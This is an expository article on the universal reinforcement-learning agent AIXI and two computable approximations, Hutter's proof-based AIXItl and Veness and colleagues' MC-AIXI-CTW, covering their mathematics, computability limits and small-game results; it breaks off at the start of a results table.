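# AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW: Two Computable Approximations of the AIXI Agent

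## The AIXI agent and why it cannot be computed

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. At every step, AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. No computer can carry out this calculation, but AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW are computable approximations of it. AIXItl, also proposed by Hutter, is a finite algorithm with an optimality theorem, but its running time is too long to be practical. MC-AIXI-CTW is a working program that learned several small games on a workstation in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010).

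Researchers use AIXI mostly as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. Readers need AIXI's definition to see what the two computable versions give up.

### The loop and the mixture

In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns a percept made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to an action. In the cheese maze, one of the test problems of Veness and colleagues, the agent is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right and then sees only which of the four neighbouring squares are walls. Finding the cheese brings a reward of 10, bumping into a wall −10 and any other step −1. Several squares look alike, so the mouse may need the history, and not only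 the latest observation, to tell where it is.

Formally, an environment is a conditional probability distribution that assigns a probability to every sequence of percepts $x_{1:n}$ given the actions $a_{1:n}$. The only restriction is that later actions cannot change the probability of earlier percepts. The next percept may therefore depend on the whole history, whereas much of reinforcement learning assumes that it depends only on the current state and action.

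The agent does not know the true environment, μ. A Bayesian agent works with a list of candidates, gives each candidate ρ a positive prior weight $w_\rho$, with the weights summing to one, and predicts with the mixture

$$\xi(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_\rho w_\rho \, \rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}).$$

After each percept, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate had assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It makes its next prediction by averaging the candidates' predictions using the new weights.

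Suppose the agent has a lever and two candidate environments. The lever pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in environment A and 0.9 in environment B. The agent starts with weight 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, so it expects a payout with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. If it pulls the lever and gets the reward, the weight of A becomes 0.375/0.6 = 0.625, the weight of B becomes 0.225/0.6 = 0.375, and the predicted chance of another payout rises to 0.65. If the lever pays nothing, the weight of B drops to 0.0625 and the predicted chance of a payout on the next pull drops to 0.525.

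### The AIXI equation

AIXI takes this scheme to its limit by admitting every program as a candidate. Let $U$ be a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), $q$ a program, $\ell(q)$ its length in bits, and $o_k$ and $r_k$ the observation and reward of cycle $k$. At time $t$, looking $m$ cycles past the present one, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

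The innermost sum in the formula runs over the programs that, when fed the actions, print exactly the percepts the agent has received, followed by those of one imagined future. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Programs that fail to reproduce the history contribute nothing, and no other updating is needed. The bracket holds the total reward of the imagined future. The alternating operators then work backwards from the last cycle, a procedure called expectimax. For each possible last action, they average over the percepts that could follow it. They keep the action with the best average, then repeat this for each earlier cycle back to the present.

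Each program $q$ is deterministic, but AIXI also covers probabilistic environments. Veness and colleagues give an equivalent form of the equation in which the innermost sum is a mixture of probabilistic environments ρ, each weighted by $2^{-K(\rho)}$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest description of ρ. This mixture is the universal mixture, written ξ from here on.

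Adding a button to the lever example shows how expectimax handles exploration. The button gives a certain reward of 0.61 in both environments, while the first pull of the lever has an expected reward of 0.6. An agent that looks one cycle ahead therefore presses the button. Over two cycles, the best plan that starts with the button earns 1.22. If the agent pulls the lever first and gets a reward, it pulls again and expects 0.65. If it gets no reward, it presses the button and gets 0.61. The expected total is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.61 = 1.234, so an agent that looks two cycles ahead pulls the lever first. Expectimax needs no separate rule for exploration because the value it computes for an action includes the benefit of the information gained, provided that information can increase reward within the horizon, the number of future steps over which the agent adds up reward.

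Veness and colleagues call AIXI's expectimax search "planning" and its mixture over programs "learning". Of the two computable versions, MC-AIXI-CTW keeps these parts separate, learning with a much smaller mixture and planning by sampling possible futures. AIXItl does not explicitly plan or learn. It runs all sufficiently short and fast programs and, among those that provably never overestimate their reward, follows the one with the highest estimate.

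### What the mixture guarantees

The case for the universal mixture rests largely on a bound on its errors. Write $h_k$ for the history up to and including the action of cycle $k$. If the true environment μ is computable, then for any sequence of actions

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu \Big[ \sum_{x_k} \big( \mu(x_k \mid h_k) - \xi(x_k \mid h_k) \big)^2 \Big] \le K(\mu) \ln 2.$$

The proof starts with a single cycle, in which the squared error is at most the relative entropy between μ and ξ, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The relative entropies of successive cycles add up to that of the whole sequence. Because the mixture includes μ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, ξ assigns every sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability. The total is therefore at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$. For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, the total expected squared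 error over an unlimited lifetime is at most 693, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 in no more than about 69,000 cycles.

The bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. Its predictions about an action it never tries can stay wrong forever, so good prediction does not ensure good behaviour. Hutter (2003) states in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be sure of approaching the best achievable average reward in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that AIXI may explore too little. Veness and colleagues' claim that AIXI will rapidly learn an accurate model and then act optimally is too strong as a general statement. Almost by definition, however, no other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are averaged using AIXI's own weights.

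### Two costs

Planning by exact expectimax takes time of order $|\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{X}|^m$, the number of action-percept pairs raised to the power of the horizon. In the cheese maze, which puts a mouse in a maze of about a dozen squares, Veness and colleagues encode an action in 2 bits, an observation in 4 and a reward in 5. That makes $2^{11}$ = 2,048 pairs per cycle, and their agent plans 8 cycles ahead, so there are $2^{88}$, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible futures. A machine that checked a billion of them per second would need roughly ten billion years to choose one move. Only three of the 32 reward codes ever occur, and counting only those reduces the number of futures to $192^8$, which the same machine would check in about 59 years.

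That computation does end, but the mixture poses a worse problem, because evaluating the innermost sum requires knowing which programs print the required percepts. A program may print the first few correctly and then stop printing, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether it is still working on the next percept or has entered an endless loop. One can run all programs in parallel, each a little longer in every round, and add $2^{-\ell(q)}$ whenever a program $q$ completes the sequence. The running total only rises, and it converges to the true value of ξ, but one cannot tell how far below that value it still is. Quantities that a program can approach from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

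A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, one for the history with the next percept and one for the history alone. Since both keep rising, the ratio can move either way, so a prediction is only limit computable, which is a weaker property. Some program produces estimates that converge to it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes such estimates as having "arbitrary but unknown precision" at any given moment.

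Programs that stop producing output also make the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can remove such programs from the mixture. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends, which for the agent means death, or as ignorance about what comes next.

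### How uncomputable AIXI is

Hutter wrote that an algorithm can still approximate AIXI's output, with answers that eventually converge to the right action, although "we can never be sure whether we have already reached it". But Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI, as originally defined, is not even limit computable.

AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines the weights. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's policy. Then one could write an environment that runs this program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. In this environment, AIXI learns that its own policy earns no reward, and its expected reward falls towards zero. But according to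 the mixture, deviating has an expected reward of at least $w$. AIXI's expected reward eventually falls below $w$, and its action is then no longer the best one, which contradicts its definition.

Limit computability fails for different reasons, one of which is ties. If two actions have the same value, their estimates converge to the same number, but which estimate is higher can keep changing forever, and the recommended action changes with it. A tie-breaking rule does not help, because applying it requires knowing that the values are equal, and no finite amount of computation can establish that two limits are equal.

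The other reason concerns agents with an infinite horizon. The original value function computes the expected reward up to cycle $m$ and lets $m$ grow without limit. It counts only histories that are still running at cycle $m$, so if a history ends, all the reward earned along it is lost from the sum. In effect, the value function conditions on surviving for ever. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward ε, after which the environment continues for ever with no further reward. The original definition assigns the higher value to the second action. The original value function is also hard to compute, because this requires knowing which histories continue for ever.

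Two changes solve these problems and make AIXI limit computable. First, the agent accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best, so it does not need to detect ties, and ε may shrink towards zero over time. Second, Leike and Hutter handle the infinite horizon with a recursive value function, which counts each reward when the agent receives it, weighted by the probability of getting that far. Rewards already counted stay in the sum, so if rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers it.

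Some of the results are stronger than others. The table uses the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how uncomputable they are. Every level above "limit computable" requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about whether programs halt.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite lifetime | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
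| Infinite horizon, original value function | At most two levels above; not limit computable for some universal machines | At most one level above; not limit computable for some universal machines |
| Infinite horizon, recursive value function | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

The proof that AIXI itself is not limit computable applies to the original infinite-horizon definition, on specially constructed universal machines. For ties between actions, Leike and Hutter prove the corresponding result for agents in particular environments, not for AIXI's own mixture. Hutter's earlier remark assumed a finite horizon, a case their paper leaves open.

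The difference matters in practice to anyone who wants to approximate AIXI. Limit computable is the highest level that an ordinary program can approach. Above it, a program could run forever on unlimited hardware without its answers settling. An approximation can converge to the ε-optimal version, but there is no way to tell from this when to stop or how much error remains. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations improve with more computing power, but steady gains require very rapidly growing amounts of it.

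The prediction bound also becomes weaker for approximations. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers a predictor that comes within η bits of the ideal mixture on its training data. In infinitely many environments, its additional error can be of order $\kappa \eta 2^{K(\mu)}$, where κ measures how much more often the agent enters some situation than it did in training. If the environment's shortest description is 20 bits long, the factor $2^{K(\mu)}$ is about a million. Planning can also make κ large, because a planner tends to steer towards situations that its model wrongly rates as good.

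Wyeth and Hutter show that with nonnegative rewards that include zero, the recursive value is lower semicomputable before one conditions on a history. A program can therefore establish a lower bound on a policy's value, even though it can never find the exact value. AIXItl relies on such bounds.

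## AIXItl: choosing among all programs within a time and length limit

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to shrink its mixture. Hutter considered this first, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Admit only those environments whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and compute each probability within $t$ steps, and weight them by length as before:

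$$\xi^{tl}(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho:\ \ell(\rho) \le l,\ t(\rho) \le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)} \, \rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}).$$

The sum is now finite and every program in it stops within the time limit, so an agent can compute $\xi^{tl}$ exactly and plan with it by expectimax. If the true environment is within the limits, it has positive weight and the agent can learn to predict it. Many prediction and classification problems are within reasonable limits, but a strong opponent in a game or the chemistry of large biomolecules may not be.

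Hutter rejected the scheme because of how it plans. Expectimax needs the probability of every possible future up to the horizon, and the bounded mixture takes roughly $2^l \cdot t$ steps to compute each one. An agent that already knows the environment and searches the same futures exhaustively takes $t$ steps for each. The mixture agent is therefore guaranteed only to do as well as any such exhaustive planner when given $2^l$ times its running time. Hutter points out that this guarantee is worth very little in chess. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are some 6 × 10¹⁴ ways to play the next ten half-moves, and a machine that checks a billion of them per second needs a week to check them all. Good chess programs skip most of these lines and reuse work from earlier moves. An exhaustive planner with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly, so matching it would be no achievement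 even without the $2^l$ slowdown.

### Programs that estimate their own reward

AIXItl puts the limits on policies instead. A candidate is any program of at most $l$ bits that chooses an action, by any method, within $t$ steps per cycle. It may store intermediate results between cycles. AIXItl runs the candidates and takes the best one's action. Hutter calls this a "best vote", as opposed to the weighted majority vote of the bounded mixture.

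To find the best candidate, AIXItl needs a score. The ideal score is the policy's value under the full mixture ξ. Let $h_{<k}$ be the history before cycle $k$, and let $R_k(p,q)$ be the total reward that policy $p$ would collect from environment program $q$ between cycle $k$ and the horizon. The value of $p$ is then

$$V_\xi^p(h_{<k}) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} R_k(p,q),$$

where $q$ ranges over all programs, of any length and running time, that reproduce the percepts in the history. Dividing by the probability of the history would give an ordinary expected reward. Hutter leaves the division out, because it would not change the ranking of the policies and without it the best achievable value is lower semicomputable.

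No algorithm can compute this value exactly, so each candidate has to come with its own estimate. In every cycle it outputs an action and a number $w$, its claimed reward. A program could print any number it liked, however, so Hutter admits only programs that never claim too much. A program $p$ is a *valid approximation*, written VA(p), if

$$w_k^p(h_{<k}) \le V_\xi^p(h_{<k}) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h_{<k}.$$

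Testing cannot establish this, because there are far too many histories to try and the right-hand side is uncomputable. AIXItl therefore requires a proof. Proofs are possible because the value has computable lower bounds. Hutter describes a series of programs $p_i$ that compute such bounds. Program $p_i$ approximates the best achievable value from below for $i$ steps, then outputs the best value found and the corresponding action. As $i$ grows, this output value approaches the highest value that any policy can reach.

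A proof can also replace a computation that would take too long. The short programs that dominate ξ may be very slow, as a short program that computes the digits of π can be. A candidate need not run such a program if there is a manageable proof that a longer, faster one produces the same output.

### The algorithm

Besides $l$ and $t$, AIXItl has a third limit, the maximum proof length $l_P$. It begins with a setup phase:

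1. Generate every binary string of length $l_P$ and check whether it encodes a proof, in some fixed formal system, that a program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that one that has not answered within $t$ steps stops, claims 0 and outputs an arbitrary action. Since rewards are never negative, 0 is always a safe claim.

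It then repeats three steps in every cycle:

4. Run all remaining programs on the history, each continuing its computation from the previous cycle.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and add it to the history.

The programs receive as input the actions that AIXItl took, which may differ from the ones they proposed. A program that AIXItl does not select in one cycle stays in the pool and can be selected later.

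Suppose there are only three programs, with values rescaled to ordinary expected rewards. Program A estimates its own value as 3, and its true value is 4. Program B's estimate is 2, and its true value is 5. Program C's estimate is 10, but no proof of C's validity fits within $l_P$. The setup phase removes C, even if its estimate is correct. AIXItl then follows A because A's estimate is higher than B's, although B is the better policy. AIXItl would have chosen a version of B with a provable estimate of 3.5 if that version also stayed within the time and length limits.

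### The theorem and its cost

Hutter's optimality theorem uses an order relation on claims. Program $p$ is *effectively more or equally intelligent* than $p'$, written $p \succeq_c p'$, if after every possible history the claim of $p$ is at least as high as that of $p'$. The theorem applies to every program $p$ that

- has length at most $l$,
- takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and
- has a proof of VA(p) of length at most $l_P$.

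For every such program $p$, AIXItl $\succeq_c p$, where AIXItl's claim is the claim of the program it follows. This follows almost immediately because $p$ is in the pool and AIXItl picks the program with the highest claim.

The algorithm's length is only of order $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$, but each cycle takes time of order $2^l \cdot t$, after a setup that takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. With $l$ = 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and $t$ = 10⁶ steps, one cycle takes about 10³⁶ steps, or about 40 billion years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. Each additional bit of program length doubles this time. The setup takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Even with $l_P$ = 1,000 bits, which is very short for a formal proof, the setup takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

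Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* presents a related algorithm that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program for it, apart from additive terms. This approach could avoid the factor $2^l$, but Hutter concedes that the additive constant is even larger.

### How far the optimality goes

The book describes AIXItl as "superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent". "Space" here means program length, not memory. More importantly, the theorem compares agents' claims about reward, not the rewards they receive. In the example with three programs, AIXItl satisfies the theorem while following the worse of the two proved policies.

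Hutter lists several reasons why AIXItl might not select a good policy. The policy may find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them with a high claim. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated policy can do without any justification, but admits that its justification may not yield a bound on value under ξ. A chess program's evaluation of a position, for instance, proves nothing about expected reward over all computable environments. A policy may also be a valid approximation but have no proof of this, or only a proof longer than $l_P$. The theorem does not cover such policies, however well they perform.

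Another difficulty is that AIXItl can change programs in every cycle, so a program may have to continue a plan that another one began. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from another player, which is usually very hard. Changing players between games is easy, so he expects little trouble in environments made up of loosely connected episodes.

Switching can even make AIXItl lose reward that it had a proof for. Suppose that A and B receive nothing in the first cycle and AIXItl takes A's action. In the second cycle, A would still collect 4 but now claims only 1, which a valid approximation may do. B can no longer follow its original plan, but it can still collect 2 and claims 2. AIXItl switches to B and ends up with 2, although it started by following a proved claim of 3. The proof assumed that A's policy would be carried out up to the horizon, which AIXItl did not do. AIXItl is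 therefore not necessarily a valid approximation, even though every program in its pool is one.

### Does AIXItl converge to AIXI?

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, stated without qualification that AIXItl converges to the behaviour of AIXI as $t$ and $l$ grow. In 2003 he wrote only that he expected convergence "in some sense", with $l_P$ growing as well. One would expect convergence because, if each program $p_i$ has a proof of validity, large enough limits admit programs whose claims are arbitrarily close to the best possible value. The winning program's claim is at least as high, and its true value lies between that claim and the best possible value, so its true value must approach the best possible value too. The limits needed may differ from cycle to cycle.

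AIXItl depends on its formal system being able to prove that the $p_i$ are valid. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a universal machine for which such proofs are impossible. In cycle $k$, this machine spends $k$ steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a formal theory of the natural numbers, and then runs the environment program. If it ever found a contradiction, it would produce an output that makes every program's claim invalid. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, so the machine computes exactly what an ordinary one does and AIXI is unaffected. But a proof in Peano arithmetic that any program is valid would also show that the search never succeeds, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. The pool is therefore empty for all values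 of $t$, $l$ and $l_P$, and AIXItl has no program to follow.

The machine is contrived, and the thesis describes it as unnatural. A stronger formal system can also avoid the problem, since standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the same construction works against any system that cannot prove its own consistency, so no system is safe for all universal machines. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) gives a convergence theorem for AIXItl. Wyeth and Hutter note that convergence follows when the value function is lower semicomputable, but depends on the strength of the proof system.

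Leike's thesis calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". Since ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, one can run a program that approximates it and stop when the time is up. This is also a computable version of AIXI, and it converges without any proof search, so it seems the better choice for someone who only wants convergence. However, convergence implies nothing about how the stopped program compares with others under the same time and length limits. AIXItl's theorem does make such a comparison, though only between the programs' claims.

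### Katayama's alternative without a length limit

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, instead keeps environments of every length. His agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), describes environments in a language in which every program terminates, such as a suitable typed lambda calculus, a formal language whose typing rules exclude endless loops. There are still infinitely many programs, but the long ones have so little weight that finitely many programs are enough to compute an action's value to any desired precision. Katayama proves this for all action values.

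Ties between actions remain a problem, as they are for AIXI. UCAI avoids them by randomly changing each program's weight by a tiny fraction, at most $2^{-64}$ in the suggested version. With probability 1, it can then compute the best action exactly.

However, a language in which every program terminates cannot express all computable environments. Katayama argues that this hardly matters, because an environment in such a language can still simulate a Turing machine by storing its tape and running the machine for a few steps in each cycle. Katayama also considers it unreasonable to expect the real world to finish an arbitrarily long computation between two of the agent's actions.

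Whether UCAI is "more powerful than AIXItl" depends on the definition of AIXItl. Katayama describes AIXItl as an agent that models the environment by Turing machines with a timeout and a length limit. This description fits the bounded mixture $\xi^{tl}$, and UCAI covers more environments than that mixture. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) correctly notes that Hutter considers bounds both on environment models and on the agent's policies. Katayama's comparison does not address the best-vote algorithm, to which the optimality theorem applies. That algorithm bounds only the policies and evaluates them under the full mixture ξ, which includes environments of any length and running time.

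The best-vote algorithm has the advantage over UCAI in the range of environments, since ξ covers every computable environment and UCAI's mixture does not. UCAI, however, maximises value under its own mixture without needing proofs of validity. But it plans by exact expectimax, with no bound on its running time, so Hutter's chess objection to the bounded mixture also applies to it. If there is a deadline, Katayama suggests choosing at random among the actions that still look best on the digits computed so far.

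## MC-AIXI-CTW: how it predicts, plans and performs

AIXItl and UCAI both keep an enormous range of programs, which makes them very slow. Veness and colleagues made running time their first concern. They chose a class of environment models that a workstation can average over exactly, and they replaced exhaustive planning with sampling. The drawback is that in these models the next percept depends only on a limited stretch of recent history.

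### Prediction suffix trees

The agent encodes its whole history as bits and predicts one bit at a time. A prediction suffix tree does this using the most recent bits. The path starts at the root and follows the branch for the latest bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on to a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. One example tree in the paper reaches a leaf after one step if the latest bit was 1, but branches again if it was 0. For the string 1110, the path follows 0 and then 1 to a leaf with a probability of 0.3.

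The agent has to estimate these probabilities from data. If a leaf's context has so far been followed by $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimate that the next bit is 1 is

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

The KT estimator's probability that the next bit is 1 starts at 1/2, and after three ones and no zeros it is 3.5/4 = 0.875. It never reaches 0 or 1, so no single unexpected bit can permanently eliminate a tree. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities assigned to its successive bits. For the sequence 01, this is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

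The shape of the tree is unknown too, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$. A tree $M$ gets the prior weight $2^{-\Gamma(M)}$, where $\Gamma(M)$ is the number of nodes in the tree, not counting leaves at depth $D$. $\Gamma(M)$ is the length of a simple binary code for the tree's shape. It takes the place of Kolmogorov complexity in AIXI and gives smaller trees more weight at the start.

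There are five trees of depth at most 2, but 458,330 of depth at most 5, and the experiments used depths from 32 to 96. Context tree weighting (CTW), a data-compression algorithm from the 1990s, avoids listing them. It keeps one full tree of depth $D$ and stores at every node $n$ the counts of the bits $h_n$ that followed that context. It then computes a weighted probability for each node from the bottom up:

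$$P^n = \begin{cases} \Pr_{kt}(h_n) & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D, \\ \tfrac12 \Pr_{kt}(h_n) + \tfrac12 P^{n0} P^{n1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that branch further. Multiplying out the product at the root gives one term for every possible tree, and the factors of ½ in that term multiply to the tree's prior weight. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so an update takes time proportional to $D$.

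Take the paper's example, with depth 2, the history 1001, and every bit treated as part of a percept. The first two bits serve only as context. The third bit, 0, comes after 10, so it counts at the root, at node 0 (latest bit 0) and at node 01 (latest bit 0, the one before it 1). The fourth bit, 1, comes after 100 and counts at the root, node 0 and node 00. The root and node 0 now both hold the sequence 01, with KT probability 1/8. Nodes 00 and 01 hold one bit each, with probability 1/2. Node 1 and its children hold nothing and have probability 1. The recursion gives

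$$P^0 = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac18 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac{3}{16}, \qquad P^{\text{root}} = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac18 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{3}{16} \cdot 1 = \tfrac{5}{32}.$$

Adding up the five trees one by one gives the same number:

| Tree | Prior weight | Probability of the two bits | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses no context | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Uses the latest bit only | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
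| Uses a second bit if the latest is 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Uses a second bit if the latest is 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Always uses two bits | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Sum | 1 | | 5/32 |

Dividing each product by 5/32 gives the updated weights. The weight of the tree without context drops from 0.5 to 0.4, while the weights of the two trees that distinguish context 00 from 01 each rise from 0.125 to 0.2, because different bits followed those contexts. To predict the next bit, the agent appends a 1, recomputes the root probability and divides it by the old value. The result is (5/64)/(5/32) = 1/2, so the agent still assigns 0 and 1 equal probability.

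### Actions and percepts

An environment model needs to predict what follows an action, but not which action the agent will take. The agent therefore adds the bits of each action to the history, where they serve as context for later bits, but does not update any counts with them. In the cheese maze, the mouse can learn that moving left from a certain place means hitting a wall, without the model tracking how often it moves left.

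*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) described an early version of the agent that used a single context tree for all percept bits. A single tree has the drawback of pooling different cases, such as the first bit of an observation and the last bit of a reward, when the same recent bits precede them. The final version, MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW), has a separate tree for each bit position in the percept. The cheese maze needs nine trees, four for the observation and five for the reward. Each tree goes one bit deeper than the one before, so it covers the earlier bits of the same percept without losing any of the history. The final agent did no worse than the early one, and did slightly better on some problems.

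### Planning by sampled futures

For planning, the agent uses ρUCT, an adaptation of a tree search called UCT that had worked well in computer Go. The search tree has one kind of node for histories where the agent must choose an action and another for histories where the environment must supply a percept. Each node stores a visit count $T$ and an average return $\hat V$. One simulation runs as follows:

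1. Selection: starting from the present history, choose actions by the formula below and draw percepts from the model, until the path leaves the part of the tree already built.
2. Expansion: add a new node there.
3. Simulation: continue with random actions and sampled percepts up to the horizon, adding up the rewards.
4. Backup: go back along the path, and at each node raise the visit count by one and include the new return in the average.

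When time runs out, the search returns the action with the highest average. It can stop after any number of simulations, and the agent can reuse the relevant part of the search tree in the next cycle.

At a node with history $h$, the search first tries every action once. After that it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

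where $m$ is the remaining horizon and rewards lie between α and β. The first term is the average return, scaled to a range of length 1. The second is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. In the cheese maze, with eight steps to go, the scaling factor is 8 × 20 = 160. Suppose that in 100 visits the search has tried "up" 80 times, with an average return of 8, and "left" 4 times, with an average of −8. With $C$ = 1 the scores are 0.29 and 1.02, and the search looks at "left" again. With $C$ = 0.1 they are 0.074 and 0.057, and it stays with "up". A small $C$ therefore gives a deep, narrow tree and a large one a shallow, bushy tree.

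The averages include returns from bad actions, so at first they are lower than the value of the best plan. As the number of simulations grows, the search picks the best action increasingly often, so the averages converge to the exact expectimax values under the model. For the cheese maze, 500 simulations per move were enough, while full expectimax would have to consider 2⁸⁸ futures.

The agent also keeps learning during each simulation. After sampling a percept, it updates the context trees as if the percept had really occurred, and draws the next one from the updated model. Without these updates, the search could not account for the value of information, such as the result of the first pull in the example of the lever and the button. When the simulation ends, the agent has to restore the trees to their earlier state. Copying them each time would be too slow, so it undoes the updates bit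 by bit in reverse order. For one move in the cheese maze, 500 simulations of 8 steps, with 9 bits per percept and about 100 nodes per bit, require about 3.6 million node updates, all of which the agent then reverses. The whole search took about half a second. The amount of computation per cycle does not grow with the length of the history, so the agent can run for millions of cycles.

### What the theory guarantees

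The guarantees apply to environments in which the next percept depends only on the last $n$ cycles, in a way that never changes. Suppose that $k$ suffix trees $M_1, \ldots, M_k$ within the depth limit, one per percept bit, describe the true environment μ, and that tree $M_i$ has $L_i$ leaves. Write Υ for the agent's mixture and $v$ for the expected reward of a policy over a horizon of at most $H$ steps. Then over a lifetime of $b$ cycles (with $b$ at least as large as every $L_i$),

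$$\sum_{t=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(v_\Upsilon - v_\mu)^2\big] \le 2H^3 r_{\max}^2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\Gamma(M_i) + L_i\big(\tfrac12 \log \tfrac{b}{L_i} + 1\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket comes from having to find the right tree, and the second from having to estimate the probability at each leaf. The right-hand side grows only logarithmically with $b$, so the average error goes to zero.

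The bound is very loose at the scale of the experiments. After 2,500 cycles of the cheese maze, when the agent was already playing almost optimally, the bound still allows a typical error of more than 90 points, even if every true tree is a single leaf. The total reward over eight cycles can vary by only 160 points. Also, a policy can be poor even if the estimate of its value is accurate.

For near-optimal behaviour, Veness and colleagues also need the environment to be *ergodic*, meaning that some policy visits every possible situation again and again, so no mistake is permanent. They prove that, for a countable class of such environments, a Bayesian agent that plans to the end of its life gets an average reward that approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows. Extending this to MC-AIXI-CTW is harder because a KT estimator averages over a continuum of probabilities, which makes the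 agent's class uncountable. They suggest replacing each estimator with a fine but countable grid of probabilities, which should behave almost identically, but concede that their argument "isn't completely rigorous". Arguably, a larger gap is that the theorem assumes exact planning over a whole lifetime, while the agent they tested looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead.

### Results on small problems

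The main tests were eight small problems, in most of which the agent sees only part of the situation. In Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time, while opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100. The theorems don't strictly cover Tiger, because the agent can listen any number of times in a row and every result matters, but a memory of about eight cycles is still plenty.

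Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents. U-Tree divides histories into states wherever a statistical test finds a difference in expected reward, and Active-LZ predicts with a scheme based on Lempel-Ziv compression. They let each agent learn while exploring, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both other agents on every problem. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain than the one with Active-LZ, because U-Tree had no public implementation and they had to write and tune their own. U-Tree was also too slow for long runs. Active-LZ could not handle TicTacToe because it has to enumerate every possible percept in each cycle.

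The table gives the resources that MC-AIXI-CTW needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on an eight-core workstation from 2010. The last two columns compare ρUCT with a simpler planner that tries each first action, then acts at random, without building a tree.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward per cycle, ρUCT | Reward per cycle, one-step rollouts |
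| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
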